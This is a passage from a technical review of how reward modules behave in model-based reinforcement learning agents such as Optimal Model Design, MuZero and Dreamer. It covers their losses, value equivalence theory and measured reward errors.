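TreeQN and D-TSN pass the error in Q back through the reward module, but they also compare the module's output with observed rewards. Optimal Model Design (OMD) drops that comparison. Bacon, Schäfer and colleagues (2019) gave this name to the problem of finding a model whose policies also perform well in the true environment, in *A Lagrangian Method for Inverse Problems in Reinforcement Learning*. Nikishin, Abachi and colleagues (2021) turned it into a method that works with neural networks, in *Control-Oriented Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Differentiation*. Their world model has a reward module and a transition function, and no loss compares the output of either with observed rewards or next states.

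Most agents train the model to predict well and then use it to collect reward, but better predictions may not lead to more reward. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes this problem. To address it, OMD trains the model only on how useful it is for control.

### Two nested problems

The inner problem fits a Q-function to the model. For a recorded state and action, the model outputs a reward r̂ and a next state, and V̂ is the value of that next state according to the current Q-function. The inner loss is the average of

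(Q − r̂ − γV̂)².

The outer problem changes the model. Its loss has the same form but uses the observed reward r and the value V of the next state that actually followed:

(Q − r − γV)².

The quantity in brackets is the Bellman error, the difference between Q and its target, the reward plus discounted value. The Q-function trains only on rewards and next states from the model. The environment's reward enters only through the outer loss, where it helps evaluate the resulting Q-function.

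The outer loss depends on the model only through the fitted Q-function, which is itself the result of an optimisation. Differentiating through every step of that optimisation would mean storing all of them. The implicit function theorem makes this unnecessary. If a condition f(θ, w) = 0 ties the fitted weights w to the model parameters θ, then

dw/dθ = −(∂f/∂w)⁻¹ · ∂f/∂θ,

and both derivatives on the right come from the solution alone.

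In an environment with one state, one action that leads back to it, and γ = 0.9, the fitted Q satisfies Q − r̂ − 0.9Q = 0. The derivative of the left side is 0.1 with respect to Q and −1 with respect to r̂, so the formula gives dQ/dr̂ = 10. Solving the equation directly gives the same result, since Q = 10r̂.

For neural networks, Nikishin and colleagues made three approximations. They replaced the exact condition on Q with the weaker one that the gradient of the inner loss is zero. They took a few inner steps per model update, by default just one, instead of solving the inner problem. And they replaced the inverse matrix in the formula with the identity matrix, which in the one-state example would turn the 10 into a 1. That gradient is ten times too small but still points the right way. The model's gradient then becomes

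−(∂L_true/∂w) · (∂²L/∂θ∂w),

where L is the inner loss and L_true the outer one. Using the true inverse brought no significant benefit, and neither did 3 or 10 inner steps. A safeguard against overestimated Q-values did matter, which they attribute to the way that training a model for return can amplify such overestimates.

The formula shows what happens to the reward module. Suppose a table holds one Q-value and one r̂ for each state and action. The first factor is then 2(Q − r − γV) and the second is −2, so the gradient on r̂ is

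4(Q − r − γV).

The training objective doesn't include the difference between r̂ and r. Training stops changing the reward output once the Bellman error in the environment is zero, which happens whenever r̂ + γV̂ = r + γV. The wrong reward-value pairs in the first section's example also meet this condition.

### A wrong model with the right Q-values

Nikishin and colleagues trained an OMD model on a small problem with two states, here called A and B, two actions and γ = 0.9, and published the result next to the original. They took the problem from *The Value Function Polytope in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), whose appendix lists the same rewards and probabilities.

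| State and action | Environment reward | Trained reward | True chance that B comes next | Next state in the trained model | Optimal Q in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, action 0 | −0.45 | 0.02 | 30% | A | 0.16 |
| A, action 1 | −0.10 | −1.64 | 1% | B | 0.06 |
| B, action 0 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 80% | B | 1.89 |
| B, action 1 | 0.50 | −1.04 | 1% | B | 0.66 |

The trained transitions are deterministic, and the Q-values determine where each one leads. For example, action 1 in state A must lead to B, because the reward output of −1.64 plus B's discounted value, 0.9 × 1.89, equals the action's Q-value of 0.06. In the environment, that action almost never reaches B. The model therefore overstates the value of the next state by nearly the maximum possible amount, and the reward output falls by 1.54 to compensate.

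For fixed Q-values, each choice of transitions has exactly one set of rewards that reproduces them, and the environment's transitions and rewards are just one such pair. In this problem, changing the transitions while keeping the Q-values can move any single reward output by up to 1.55. For action 1, in both states, the trained reward is as far from the environment's as these Q-values allow. Someone reading the module would conclude that action 1 in state B carries a heavy penalty, but no action in the problem earns a higher reward.

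Replacing all four trained rewards with the environment's makes the agent worse if it plans again with the trained transitions. Both actions in B then seem to earn 0.50 per step for ever, so B appears to have a value of 5. Action 1 in state A appears to lead straight to B, which gives it a value of −0.10 + 4.5 = 4.40, against 3.51 for action 0. The agent therefore switches to action 1, but in the real environment that action earns −0.10 per step and leaves the agent in A 99% of the time. The true value of A drops from 0.16 to −0.81, even if the agent picks the better action in B.

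The opposite swap does no damage here because the trained rewards with the true transitions still favour action 0 in both states, but that is luck. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies a similar ambiguity in rewards inferred from behaviour. It proves that, for a wide class of methods, a reward learned under one transition function can have the wrong optimal policies under another, even when the two functions are close.

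### CartPole and HalfCheetah

The main experiments use CartPole, where the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright and the maximum return is 500. To make accurate modelling hard, Nikishin and colleagues limited the reward and transition networks to between 1 and 12 units per hidden layer. They compared OMD with an agent that trains the same networks on prediction error. OMD earned higher returns when the networks were small, and some of its runs reached 500 even with one hidden unit per layer.

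The conference version of the paper (2022) reports the mean squared error in the predicted next state for both the model and an untrained network with random weights.

| Hidden units per layer | Trained on prediction | OMD | Random network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 8.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 5.8 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 4.3 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.001 | 17.8 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 0.00001 | 11.6 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 0.00001 | 5.7 | 1.5 |

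OMD's predictions are worse than random at every model size. In one run, a model with a single hidden unit predicted an almost constant cart velocity and an unrealistic cart position, yet its agent reached a return of 500. The prediction-trained network of the same size used its capacity to model the fluctuations in velocity, and its agent did much worse.

The bottom row is more surprising than the top one because lack of capacity can't explain OMD's error of 5.7. With the same 12 hidden units, the prediction-trained network learned a nearly perfect model. Many models give good Q-values, and nothing in OMD's training favours the accurate ones.

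All these errors concern next states. Nikishin and colleagues measured no reward error in the main text or the appendices, and the four rewards in the two-state example are the only trained reward outputs they published. They could easily have checked the reward error in CartPole, where the environment returns a reward of 1 at every step. The two-state example makes a large error there likely, but its actual size is unknown.

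The other experiments also measured return. When the researchers added 16 to 512 dimensions of noise to the CartPole state, OMD lost less return than the prediction-trained agent. The same was true on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, both with small models and with added noise.

### The argument for decision-aware training

OMD's defenders argue that a model too small to be accurate should make its errors where they don't affect decisions. Training on prediction error doesn't encourage this, because it penalizes equally large errors equally, whether they are in a noisy pixel or in the distance to a cliff edge.

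Wang, Fan and Huang (2026) tested this premise in *Not All Errors Matter*. Their grid world has six state variables that matter for the task, such as the positions of the agent and a key, and six that don't, such as the position of a wandering distractor. They added noise to a perfect model and varied which variables it affected. Two models differed by 1% in total error, but the one with noise mostly on irrelevant variables succeeded on 97% of episodes, while the one with noise mostly on relevant variables succeeded on 37%. Across 55 models, the rank correlation with success was −0.25 for total error and −0.84 for error on the relevant variables. The planner used the true reward throughout, so the result supports a selective transition function but doesn't show any benefit from letting the reward module drift.

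Nikishin and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument. Let ε_r be the largest reward error of a model, ε_p the largest error in its transition probabilities and r_max the largest reward. The error in the resulting optimal Q-values is then at most

ε_r/(1 − γ) + γ ε_p r_max / (2(1 − γ)²).

For OMD, ε is the largest gap between r̂ + γV̂ and r + γV, where V̂ and V are expected next-state values under the OMD model's own Q-function. The OMD bound is ε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, this bound is 10ε, and the bound in terms of ε_r and ε_p is 10ε_r + 45ε_p r_max.

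The OMD bound is tighter, but it holds for any model, with ε computed for that model. The proof of the longer bound combines it with the fact that ε is at most ε_r + 4.5ε_p r_max. The two bounds are equal in the worst case, when reward and transition errors add up. They differ when the errors cancel, as in the two-state problem, where ε is zero up to rounding and the reward error is 1.54. The cancellation that makes the OMD bound tighter also makes the reward module unreadable.

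The capacity argument also applies less naturally to rewards than to next states, because a next state may have thousands of components, most of them irrelevant, while the reward is a single number that planning always uses. The best argument for letting the learned reward drift from the environment's is that it can compensate for errors in the transitions. If a small model must get its transitions wrong, a correct reward can lead to worse plans, as it did above when the environment's rewards replaced the trained ones. Talvitie found the same with a hand-written reward function in a flawed model.

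Most work on decision-aware training has not had to settle this question. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) surveys 46 papers and assumes throughout that the reward function is known. Its formula for OMD therefore uses the true reward in the inner problem, where Nikishin and colleagues use a learned one. The survey groups OMD with TreeQN as methods that make planning differentiable. It also shows how much the performance gains depend on small models. One method weights next-state errors by how strongly the value estimate responds to them. With a large enough network, it converged to roughly the same solution as ordinary prediction training, and it did better only with fewer layers or distracting inputs. Another method, which matches policy gradients, did no better than prediction training on simulated robots.

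More recent papers tend to keep a prediction loss and modify it. *Gibbs Variational Last Layers for Long-Horizon Dynamics Learning* (2026) lists methods that reweight prediction error by policy gradients or gradients of the value function. *All AI Models are Wrong, but Some are Optimal* (2025) proposes adding decision terms to a loss that also has accuracy terms. Wei and colleagues describe a direct successor to OMD by Bansal and colleagues (2023), in which the outer problem learns only how to weight the different prediction errors and the model still trains to predict. A design like this could keep the reward loss at full weight while the transition function specialises, but a learned weighting could also reduce the weight on the reward loss.

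### Changing the reward after training

Using OMD's gradient without its learned reward removes one problem but leaves another. In *Decision-Focused Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Reward Transfer*, Sharma, Parbhoo and colleagues (2023) supplied the reward function and trained only the transition model for return. They then changed the reward, as a doctor might for a patient who tolerates side effects badly, and planned again with the same transition model.

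Models trained for return on the original reward often did badly when the reward changed. In a simple navigation task and a second synthetic task, they transferred worse than models trained on prediction. In a simulator of chemotherapy, the root mean squared error in predicted drug concentration was 3.9 for the return-trained linear model and 0.14 for the prediction-trained one. The return-trained model had also learned that tumour size affects drug concentration, which it doesn't. Models that were equally good for the original reward gave very different returns under new ones.

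This matters for anyone who hopes to steer an agent by editing its reward module, because even if the module is perfectly accurate, the transition model may be accurate only where the old reward made accuracy useful. Similarly, Wang and colleagues found that the ranking of two models with the same total error reversed when a new task made a previously irrelevant variable important. Sharma and colleagues derive a guarantee for a changed reward, but it is very weak. With γ = 0.9, it limits the error in Q to 90 times the largest reward, while Q itself can't exceed 10 times that reward.

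The proposed remedy is to train the transitions for a range of rewards at once, while keeping the return on the original reward high. In the cancer simulator, for patients limited to four to six doses, plans from this model shrank tumours by about 35%, compared with 20% for the model trained on one reward. The designer has to specify the range in advance, so the method protects only against reward edits the designer anticipated.

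### Mismatched No More: a separate correction

Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, also train the model and policy on a single objective, but they leave the environment reward recognisable inside it. The policy trains in the learned model on an augmented reward,

r̃ = (1 − γ) log r + log(p/q) − (1 − γ) log(1 − γ).

Here r is the environment reward, which must be positive, p is the probability of the next state in the environment and q is its probability in the model. The last term is a constant. If the model gives a transition probability 0.8 and its true probability is 0.2, the middle term is log 0.25, or about −1.4, so the policy loses reward for relying on a transition that the model makes too likely. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that, for any model and policy, the expected sum of discounted augmented rewards in the model never exceeds the logarithm of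 the true expected return, so raising this sum raises a lower bound on that logarithm.

The true probability p is unknown, so a classifier learns to tell real transitions from the model's. If C is its estimate of the probability that a transition is real, log(C/(1 − C)) stands in for log(p/q). This term is 0 when C = 0.5, where the classifier can't tell the two apart, and about −2.2 when C = 0.1. The practical formula adds it to log r, without the factor 1 − γ. The guarantee assumes a perfect classifier.

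A separate network predicts the environment reward for use in this formula. The classifier provides the correction for a wrong model, so the predicted reward and the correction are separate numbers, whereas in OMD the correction ends up in r̂. In one grid world, Eysenbach and colleagues forced the model to treat each 3 × 3 block of cells alike, which blurred the obstacles. The correction penalised the policy near obstacles and the agent reached the goal, but without it the agent tried to walk through a wall. A value iteration network can make up for the same kind of modelling error by changing its reward map, as described in the previous section.

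The transitions remain inaccurate on purpose. Training rewards the model for reaching valuable states as well as for fooling the classifier, so it becomes optimistic in a stochastic environment. In a grid world where random noise pushed the agent equally in all directions, the learned noise pointed towards the goal, which sped up learning. Reusing those transitions for other goals in the grid world didn't slow learning on dissimilar tasks and could speed it up on similar ones, a better outcome than Sharma and colleagues had with a different method and setting. The logarithm makes some reward edits awkward because setting a reward to 0 sends log r to minus infinity.

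For continuous-control tasks, the correction hurt performance by discouraging exploration, so Eysenbach and colleagues removed it from the policy's reward. The policy then trained on the ordinary reward in a model that still had the optimistic objective, and the guarantee no longer applied. In one simulated task, the model predicted that the puck would slide towards the robot arm before the arm touched it. This version did about as well as a strong method with a prediction-trained model on three locomotion tasks and better on four manipulation tasks. The main text plots Q-value accuracy and model error, but not the reward network's error.

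## A reward loss on a shared representation: MuZero

In Optimal Model Design, the reward output could compensate for wrong transitions because no loss compared it with observed rewards. In Atari games, MuZero has such a loss at every step of a short rollout, but it has no comparable loss for its transitions. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, explain that the latent state has no environment meaning and exists only to predict future rewards, values and policies. The losses on all three predictions train the same latent state, with no stop-gradient between them.

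### One training step

MuZero has an encoder and two other networks. The dynamics network combines the transition function and the reward module. The prediction network takes a latent state and outputs a value and a policy (a probability for each action).

To choose an action, the agent runs a tree search. Each simulation follows a path of imagined actions, adds a new state at the end, and passes back the discounted sum of the predicted rewards on the path plus the value of the new state. The agent then chooses an action according to how many simulations went through each one.

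A training step starts at some point in a stored game. The encoder processes the observation at that point, and the dynamics network then runs for K = 5 steps on the actions that the agent actually took next. The reward target at each step is the environment reward for that action. In Atari, the value target is the discounted sum of the next ten observed rewards plus the search's value estimate for the state that follows them. The policy target is the share of the search's visits that each action received. The total loss is

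L = Σ ℓʳ(uₖ, rₖ) + Σ ℓᵛ(zₖ, vₖ) + Σ ℓᵖ(πₖ, pₖ) + c‖θ‖²,

where u, z and π are the targets and r, v and p are the network's outputs. The last term penalises large weights. The value and policy sums run from k = 0 to K, and the reward sum starts at 1 because the encoder outputs no reward.

As in value prediction networks, the value loss applies only to v, so an error in the predicted reward can't cancel an error in the predicted value. The predicted reward can still drift from the environment reward, because the value and policy losses also train the encoder and the dynamics network.

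Schrittwieser and colleagues scale these gradients in two places. They multiply each loss by 1/K, so the total stays about the same size however many steps the model runs, and they halve the gradient at the start of the dynamics network. A loss at step five passes back through that network five times, so only 1/32 of its gradient reaches the encoder.

The scaling is the same for rewards and values at any given step, but it affects the encoder unevenly. The gradient from the value loss at step 0 reaches the encoder without halving, while even the earliest reward gradient is halved. If all the gradients started out equally large, the encoder would receive about twice as much from the value losses as from the reward losses (1.97 against 0.97, before the common factor of 1/K).

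MuZero Reanalyze, a variant that learns from less data, gives the value loss a weight of 0.25 and leaves the reward and policy losses at 1. Schrittwieser and colleagues lowered the weight to keep the value function from overfitting, but this should also reduce drift in the reward module. In the first section's example, where one latent number served both outputs, the value loss pulled the reward output from 2 to 2.4. With a weight of 0.25, the reward output would rise only to 2.25.

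### What the reward module means in Go and in Atari

In board games, MuZero has no reward-prediction loss. A footnote in the paper's main text mentions a squared error for rewards in chess, Go and shogi, but according to the appendix on training, the board-game agents omit the reward loss, and the summary of equations sets it to zero. These games give no reward before the end, and the value target is the final result: −1, 0 or 1. The search assumes no intermediate rewards, so it needs only the value estimates. A Go agent's reward output is therefore meaningless, since no loss trains it and the search doesn't use it. To find out what the agent is planning for, one has to look at the value module, which predicts who will win.

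In Atari the reward loss is active, but it does not compare the two numbers directly. The target is first compressed with the function

h(x) = sign(x)(√(|x| + 1) − 1 + 0.001x),

and the module outputs probabilities for the 601 whole numbers from −300 to 300. A compressed target of 3.7 becomes a weight of 0.3 on 3 and 0.7 on 4, and a cross-entropy loss trains the probabilities to match. Schrittwieser and colleagues found this more stable than a squared error when rewards vary widely in size. To read the predicted reward, one averages the 601 numbers by their probabilities and undoes the compression.

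The result is accurate when the latent state determines the reward, but not when the reward is uncertain. Suppose that, given the latent state, an action is equally likely to give a reward of 0 or 100. The compressed value of 100 is about 9.15, so a perfectly trained module's prediction averages 4.57, and undoing the compression gives about 30 instead of the true mean of 50. A person reading the module's output would underestimate large but uncertain rewards.

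The reward module also contributes little to MuZero's planning. MuZero's discount factor in Atari is 0.997. If a game gives a steady reward, five predicted rewards make up only 1.5% of the estimated return, and the value at the end of the path makes up the rest. Editing the reward module would change neither that value nor the policy that guides the search.

MuZero scored a median of 2,041% of the human level across 57 Atari games and beat the previous best agent in 42 of them. The paper reports neither the reward module's error nor an Atari run without the reward loss, so these results don't show how accurate the module was or how much its loss contributed.

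### What value equivalence requires of the reward

Value equivalence is the theory that best explains why MuZero can plan well without a realistic model. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) defines it using the Bellman operator. Given a policy and a function v of the state, this operator returns the average of r + γv(next state) under that policy. A model is value equivalent to the environment for a set of policies and a set of functions if its Bellman operator gives the same result as the environment's for every policy and function in those sets.

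This can be a strict condition on the reward module. If the set of functions includes the zero function, the operator applied to it returns only the reward. If the policies also include every deterministic one, the predicted reward must be correct for every action in every state. Adding more functions constrains the transitions too, until only an exact copy of the environment meets the condition.

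Proper value equivalence is a weaker condition. It requires each policy in the set to have the same value function in the model as in the environment, but it doesn't require correct rewards. Suppose state A has reward 0 and leads to state B, which gives reward 1 per step forever, with γ = 0.9 and only one action available. B then has value 10 and A has value 9. A model in which A has reward 0.9 and leads back to itself also gives A a value of 9, so it is properly value equivalent for every possible policy, although its reward for A is wrong. If someone changes B's reward to 0, A's true value drops to 0, but its value in the model stays at 9.

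Grimm and colleagues prove that planning in a model of this kind gives an optimal policy if the equivalence holds for all deterministic policies. Leaving out even one policy can break the guarantee, since that policy might be the only optimal one. In a grid world with four rooms, they sampled a properly value-equivalent model whose trajectories included many diagonal moves that the environment doesn't allow. The errors cancel out, so every policy still has the right value in the model.

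They then connect the theory to a simplified MuZero loss, with squared errors for rewards and values and no policy term. With π for the policy that collects the data, they prove that

C × (expected loss) ≥ (proper value-equivalence error for π)².

The error on the right is how much the model's K-step backup changes π's true value function. The proof uses the facts that an average squared error is at least as large as the square of the average error, and that errors in the predicted rewards and in the final value together bound the error in the backup. It assumes that the search's value estimates equal the value module's output, and that the largest error in the value function is at most a fixed multiple of its typical error.

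With MuZero's Atari settings, the formula for C gives at least 4,700, so an expected loss of 0.01 would still allow a value error of almost 7. The result explains why reducing MuZero's loss pushes the model towards correct values, but it gives little information about how accurate a particular trained model is.

The loss includes the reward error, so driving it to zero would make the predicted rewards match the observed ones wherever the agent collected data. Proper value equivalence alone doesn't guarantee this, as the model with a reward of 0.9 shows. Any accuracy in MuZero's reward module therefore comes from its reward loss, not from value equivalence. The bound also covers only one policy, while the guarantee of optimal planning requires covering all deterministic policies. Grimm and colleagues tried to narrow this gap by storing past policies and adding a value loss for them. This raised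 the median Atari score but placed no new constraint on the reward module.

### When the value loss selects the wrong model

The proof replaces the average squared error with the square of the average error, which discards the variance of the predictions. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, show that this variance can mislead training. They call a loss calibrated if every model that minimises it also minimises the loss it stands in for. Whether MuZero's value loss is calibrated depends on whether the model predicts one next state or samples from several.

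Suppose an action leads to a state worth 0 or a state worth 10, with equal probability. A perfect stochastic model draws one of the two independently of what happened in the environment. Its prediction differs from the real outcome by 10 half the time, so its average squared error is 50. A model that always predicts a state worth 5 is off by 5 every time, so its average squared error is 25. Training therefore favours the second model, although neither real outcome is worth 5.

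Voelcker and colleagues correct this by drawing several samples from the model, estimating the variance of their values and subtracting it from the loss. In the example, the variance is 25 for the stochastic model and 0 for the other, so both losses become 25. The losses should be equal because both models give the right expected value. Even with this correction and a perfect stochastic model, the loss still pulls the values of both states towards 5, because it pairs each sampled state with an unrelated real outcome. Voelcker and colleagues recommend training the value module with an ordinary value loss on states that really occurred.

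The original MuZero avoids the problem because its model is deterministic. Voelcker and colleagues prove that the value loss is calibrated for deterministic models, even in a random environment. They also prove that, under certain continuity conditions, some deterministic latent model gives the right expected next value. In their experiments on small random environments, the correction for stochastic models gave the lowest value errors, except where the environment was nearly deterministic. In simulated control tasks, correcting the MuZero-style loss clearly improved returns for a humanoid but had less effect for a dog.

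None of these experiments tests the reward module, and the small environments used the true reward function. But the argument seems to extend to a reward loss on sampled states. Suppose two equally likely states have rewards of 0 and 1. At the first step of the rollout, the reward module receives an encoded real state and the correct target. At the second step it receives a sampled state, but the target comes from an independently drawn real state, so the average target is 0.5 for both states. With a squared loss and equal weight on the two steps, the module would output 0.25 and 0.75 instead of 0 and 1. This inference from the paper's argument suggests that a reward loss can itself cause errors when the model samples its states.

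### Measured errors in predicted rewards

He and colleagues tested what trained MuZero agents had learned. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, 30 on Lunar Lander, in which the agent lands a spacecraft, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. The appendix to the later version gives the figure of 20, while the earlier version and the table of settings give 10. They then compared summed rewards as described in the first section.

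| What the model evaluated | Steps (Cart Pole / Lunar Lander / Breakout) | Error |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own policy | Up to 10 / 10 / 5 | Close to zero for short horizons, growing with the horizon |
| Every possible action sequence | 8 / 4 / 4 | Larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose |
| The same agent's policies from other points in training | 10 / 10 / 5 | Smallest for the policy from the model's own point in training |
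| The same, over a longer horizon | 50 / 50 / 50 | Much larger, with the same overall pattern |

He and colleagues plotted the errors without listing the values, so the evidence shows trends more clearly than sizes. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training made large errors when they evaluated the better policies that the same agent learned later. A planner with such a model may fail to recognise a better policy even if its search finds one. The effect was weaker in Breakout, possibly because five steps are too few for the policies' rewards to differ much.

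They also tested planning without the value module. The search estimated the value of each new state by simulating random actions inside the model, so its choices depended on the predicted rewards and transitions. When all actions started with equal probability, the search worked to some extent in Cart Pole, though far less well than when it used the true environment as its model, and it failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. When the learned policy guided the search, it improved on that policy in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander but not in Breakout.

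In a further Cart Pole test, errors along the simulated paths were smaller with this guidance than without it, confirming that the guidance keeps the search where the model is more accurate. This protects the score, but it also makes good play weak evidence that the reward module is accurate on actions the agent rarely takes.

Cart Pole also shows why the summed error can't separate reward mistakes from transition mistakes. The reward is 1 at every step until the pole falls. If the pole falls after seven steps of a ten-step sequence, the true sum is about 7, but a model that keeps predicting 1 gives about 10. The sum is the same whether the transition function failed to represent the fall or the reward module failed to respond to it. At a horizon of one step, the transition function isn't used, because the reward module reads the encoded real state. The small errors at short horizons are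 therefore good evidence that the module is accurate for the agent's usual actions.

The sum can also hide reward errors. With γ = 0.997, predicting a reward of 1 one step late changes the discounted sum by at most 0.003, even though the predicted reward is wrong by 1 at two steps. Errors on different action sequences can also cancel, because He and colleagues average a policy's errors before taking the absolute value.

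Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, measured the reward error at each step separately and found a timing problem of this kind. In Pong, the reward and value errors spiked periodically, which they attribute to the model predicting scored and conceded points at the wrong time. Someone using the module to see which action earns the point would get the wrong answer at those moments, even though the agent averaged 19.65 out of a possible 21 points in its latest training games.

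To see what the latent states contained, Guei and colleagues added two things to MuZero: a decoder that reconstructs the screen and a loss that aligns predicted latent states with encoded ones. Both additions shape the latent state that the reward module reads, so a standard agent's reward errors may differ. They also measured reward error only after the model had run forward for several steps. Also applying the reward module to the encoding of each real observation would show how much of the error came from the transitions.

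### Situations missing from the training data

The reward loss applies only to steps in the agent's stored experience. Guei and colleagues tested the final model on 500 games from the beginning of training and 500 from the end. Its errors were generally larger on the early games, which contained situations the agent no longer encountered. A module can therefore be accurate for current play but inaccurate for situations the agent met long ago or never.

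When a useful cue and an accidental one always occur together in the data, the loss can't show which one the module relies on. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained a reward model for a simulated robot that feeds a patient. They used more than 52,000 comparisons between pairs of attempts, and the spoon almost always approached from the front. The model learned to reward a smaller signed distance between spoon and mouth instead of a smaller absolute distance. Both distances rank attempts the same way while the spoon is in front of the face, but the signed distance keeps falling as the spoon moves behind the head.

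The reward model ranked 97.6% of held-out pairs correctly. Tien and colleagues then trained a robot to maximise the learned reward and compared this robot with one trained on the true reward.

| Robot trained on | Learned reward | True reward | Successful feeding |
|---|---|---|---|
| The learned reward model | 277 | −27 | 60% |
| The true reward | 124 | 129 | 99% |

In a task where the robot scratches an itch, the learned reward model had a held-out accuracy of 92.8%, but the robot trained with it succeeded 1.3% of the time, against 97% with the true reward. The learned model scored the worse robot more than twice as highly, so poor training did not cause the failure.

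Tien and colleagues fitted their model to preferences, whereas MuZero fits its reward module to observed rewards, but the same ambiguity can arise in both cases. If every recorded spoon position is in front of the face, a module that uses the signed distance and one that uses the absolute distance produce identical numbers, so a squared error can't separate them. The reward model in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, described in the first section, was fitted to the environment's reward and still went wrong when a second goal block appeared.

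Observed rewards can mislead a policy in the same way. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an agent learned a game in which a coin always lay at the end of the level. When the coin's position was random, the agent still went to the end and often skipped the coin. This was a failure of the policy, so it doesn't establish that a reward module would make the same mistake.

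If a planning agent's reward module relies on the wrong cue, improving the transition model won't fix that. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that doing so could make things worse, because the agent would then plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

MuZero has one protection the feeding robot lacked, because it keeps training its reward module while it acts. If the module overestimates the reward for moving the spoon behind the head, the agent will try the movement, observe a low reward and correct the prediction. The same process doesn't reliably correct predictions that are too low. The agent avoids actions it expects to give little reward, and the learned policy makes the search less likely to try them, so the agent may never observe their real reward.

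## Keeping the actor and critic from changing the world model: Dreamer

MuZero's value and policy losses train the latent state that its reward module reads. Dreamer, a series of agents by Danijar Hafner and co-workers, closes most of this route by splitting training in two. The world model learns from recorded experience. The actor and critic learn from imagined rollouts that start at recorded states, and the losses on these rollouts update only the actor and the critic. Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2020), in *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models*, describe this rule for DreamerV2, the second version: the world model stays fixed while the actor and critic learn, so their gradients don't affect its latent states. DreamerV3 relaxes the rule in one place, and several similar agents relax it much further. (Dreamer 4, which Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap present in *Training Agents Inside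 of Scalable World Models*, belongs with the frozen world models in a later section.)

### What the reward loss trains

In DreamerV2 and DreamerV3, the latent state has two parts, h and z. A recurrent network carries the memory vector h from step to step, and the encoder combines h with the current image to produce the vector z. The reward module, the decoder that reconstructs the image, and the module that predicts whether the episode continues all take both h and z as input. The reward module in the lunar-lander study below takes only z. Imagined rollouts have no images, so another network predicts z from h alone, and a matching loss pulls this prediction and the encoder's z together.

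These losses train the whole world model jointly. The reward loss passes back through the reward module into the encoder and the recurrent network, so it can make the latent state keep whatever the reward depends on. But the image loss and the matching loss change the latent state too. They can also cause drift, and shielding the world model from the actor and critic does nothing to prevent that. (The next section covers how much weight the reward loss should have against them.)

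*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) also changed how DreamerV3's reward module represents a number, which removes MuZero's bias on large but uncertain rewards. DreamerV3 spaces the possible reward values exponentially but averages them at their true size, so a perfectly trained module would output the true mean.

### How the actor learns from predicted rewards

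*Dream to Control* (2019) introduced the first version of Dreamer, in which the actor learns from the gradient of the imagined return. This gradient runs back through the predicted values, rewards, states and actions, so it passes through the reward module before it reaches the actor.

Suppose an action a leads to the latent state z = a, and the reward module outputs 2z. The gradient of the predicted reward is 2 with respect to the action and a with respect to the module's multiplier. Dreamer uses the first gradient to update the actor and discards the second. If it used both, the module would learn to predict more reward for the same state. Dreamer prevents this only by excluding the module's weights from the actor's optimiser, since a stop-gradient at the module's output would also block the gradient that the actor needs.

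DreamerV2 can also train the actor with Reinforce, which needs no gradient from the model. The agent samples an action, computes the imagined return that follows and subtracts the critic's estimate. It then makes the action more likely if the difference is positive and less likely if it is negative. DreamerV2 used Reinforce for Atari and the gradient through the model for continuous control. DreamerV3 uses Reinforce for both.

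Errors in the reward module affect the two methods differently. Suppose the module's error rises from 0 to 0.01 as the latent state changes by 0.001. The prediction is never off by more than 0.01, but the error adds a slope of 10 where the true slope is 2, so for an actor that follows the gradient, most of that gradient would come from the error. With Reinforce, the same error changes an action's estimated return by at most 0.01.

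| Version | Reward loss trains the latent state | Critic's loss on imagined states trains it | Critic's loss on recorded states trains it | What the actor learns from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV1 | Yes | No | No such loss | Gradient through the model |
| DreamerV2 | Yes | No | No such loss | Reinforce on Atari, gradient through the model in continuous control |
| DreamerV3 | Yes | No | Yes | Reinforce |

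### The critic's loss on recorded states

DreamerV3's critic learns from imagined rollouts with a loss weight of 1 and from recorded sequences with a weight of 0.3. Hafner and colleagues added the second loss to improve value estimates where rewards are hard to predict. When describing this loss, they don't say whether its gradient reaches the world model, but one of their ablations stops reward and value gradients from shaping the latent state, which implies that value gradients normally reach it.

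Two other sources confirm this. PyTorch's *DreamerV3 in a nutshell*, which documents the library's version of the agent, explains that the recorded latent states stay attached to the gradient calculation, so this loss also trains the world model's representation. Imagined rollouts, however, start from detached states. *R2-Dreamer* (Morihira, Nahar and colleagues, 2026) also lists the value objective among the losses that supervise the encoder in DreamerV3.

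The separation is therefore partial. In the first section's example, where equal weights moved the reward output from 2 to 2.4, a weight of 0.3 on the value loss would move it to 2.27. A stop-gradient on the recorded states would prevent this shift and still let the critic learn from them.

The recorded loss also helps because its targets contain observed rewards. The target for a recorded state is the next observed reward plus a discounted mix of the following state's imagined return (5%) and its target (95%). Errors in the reward module still enter through the imagined returns, but they affect the target much less than in a rollout where every reward is predicted.

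This loss makes it harder to change the agent's goal by editing the reward module. With DreamerV2, it should be enough to edit the module, switch off the reward loss that would undo the edit, and retrain the actor and critic in imagination. With DreamerV3, the stored rewards would also have to be relabelled, because the critic's recorded targets would still contain the old rewards and pull it towards the old goal.

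### False rewards at the start of training

The actor and critic learn from the reward module's outputs even when they are wrong. Hafner and colleagues noticed that early in training, when the reward module and the critic started with random weights, they could predict large rewards that did not exist, which delayed learning.

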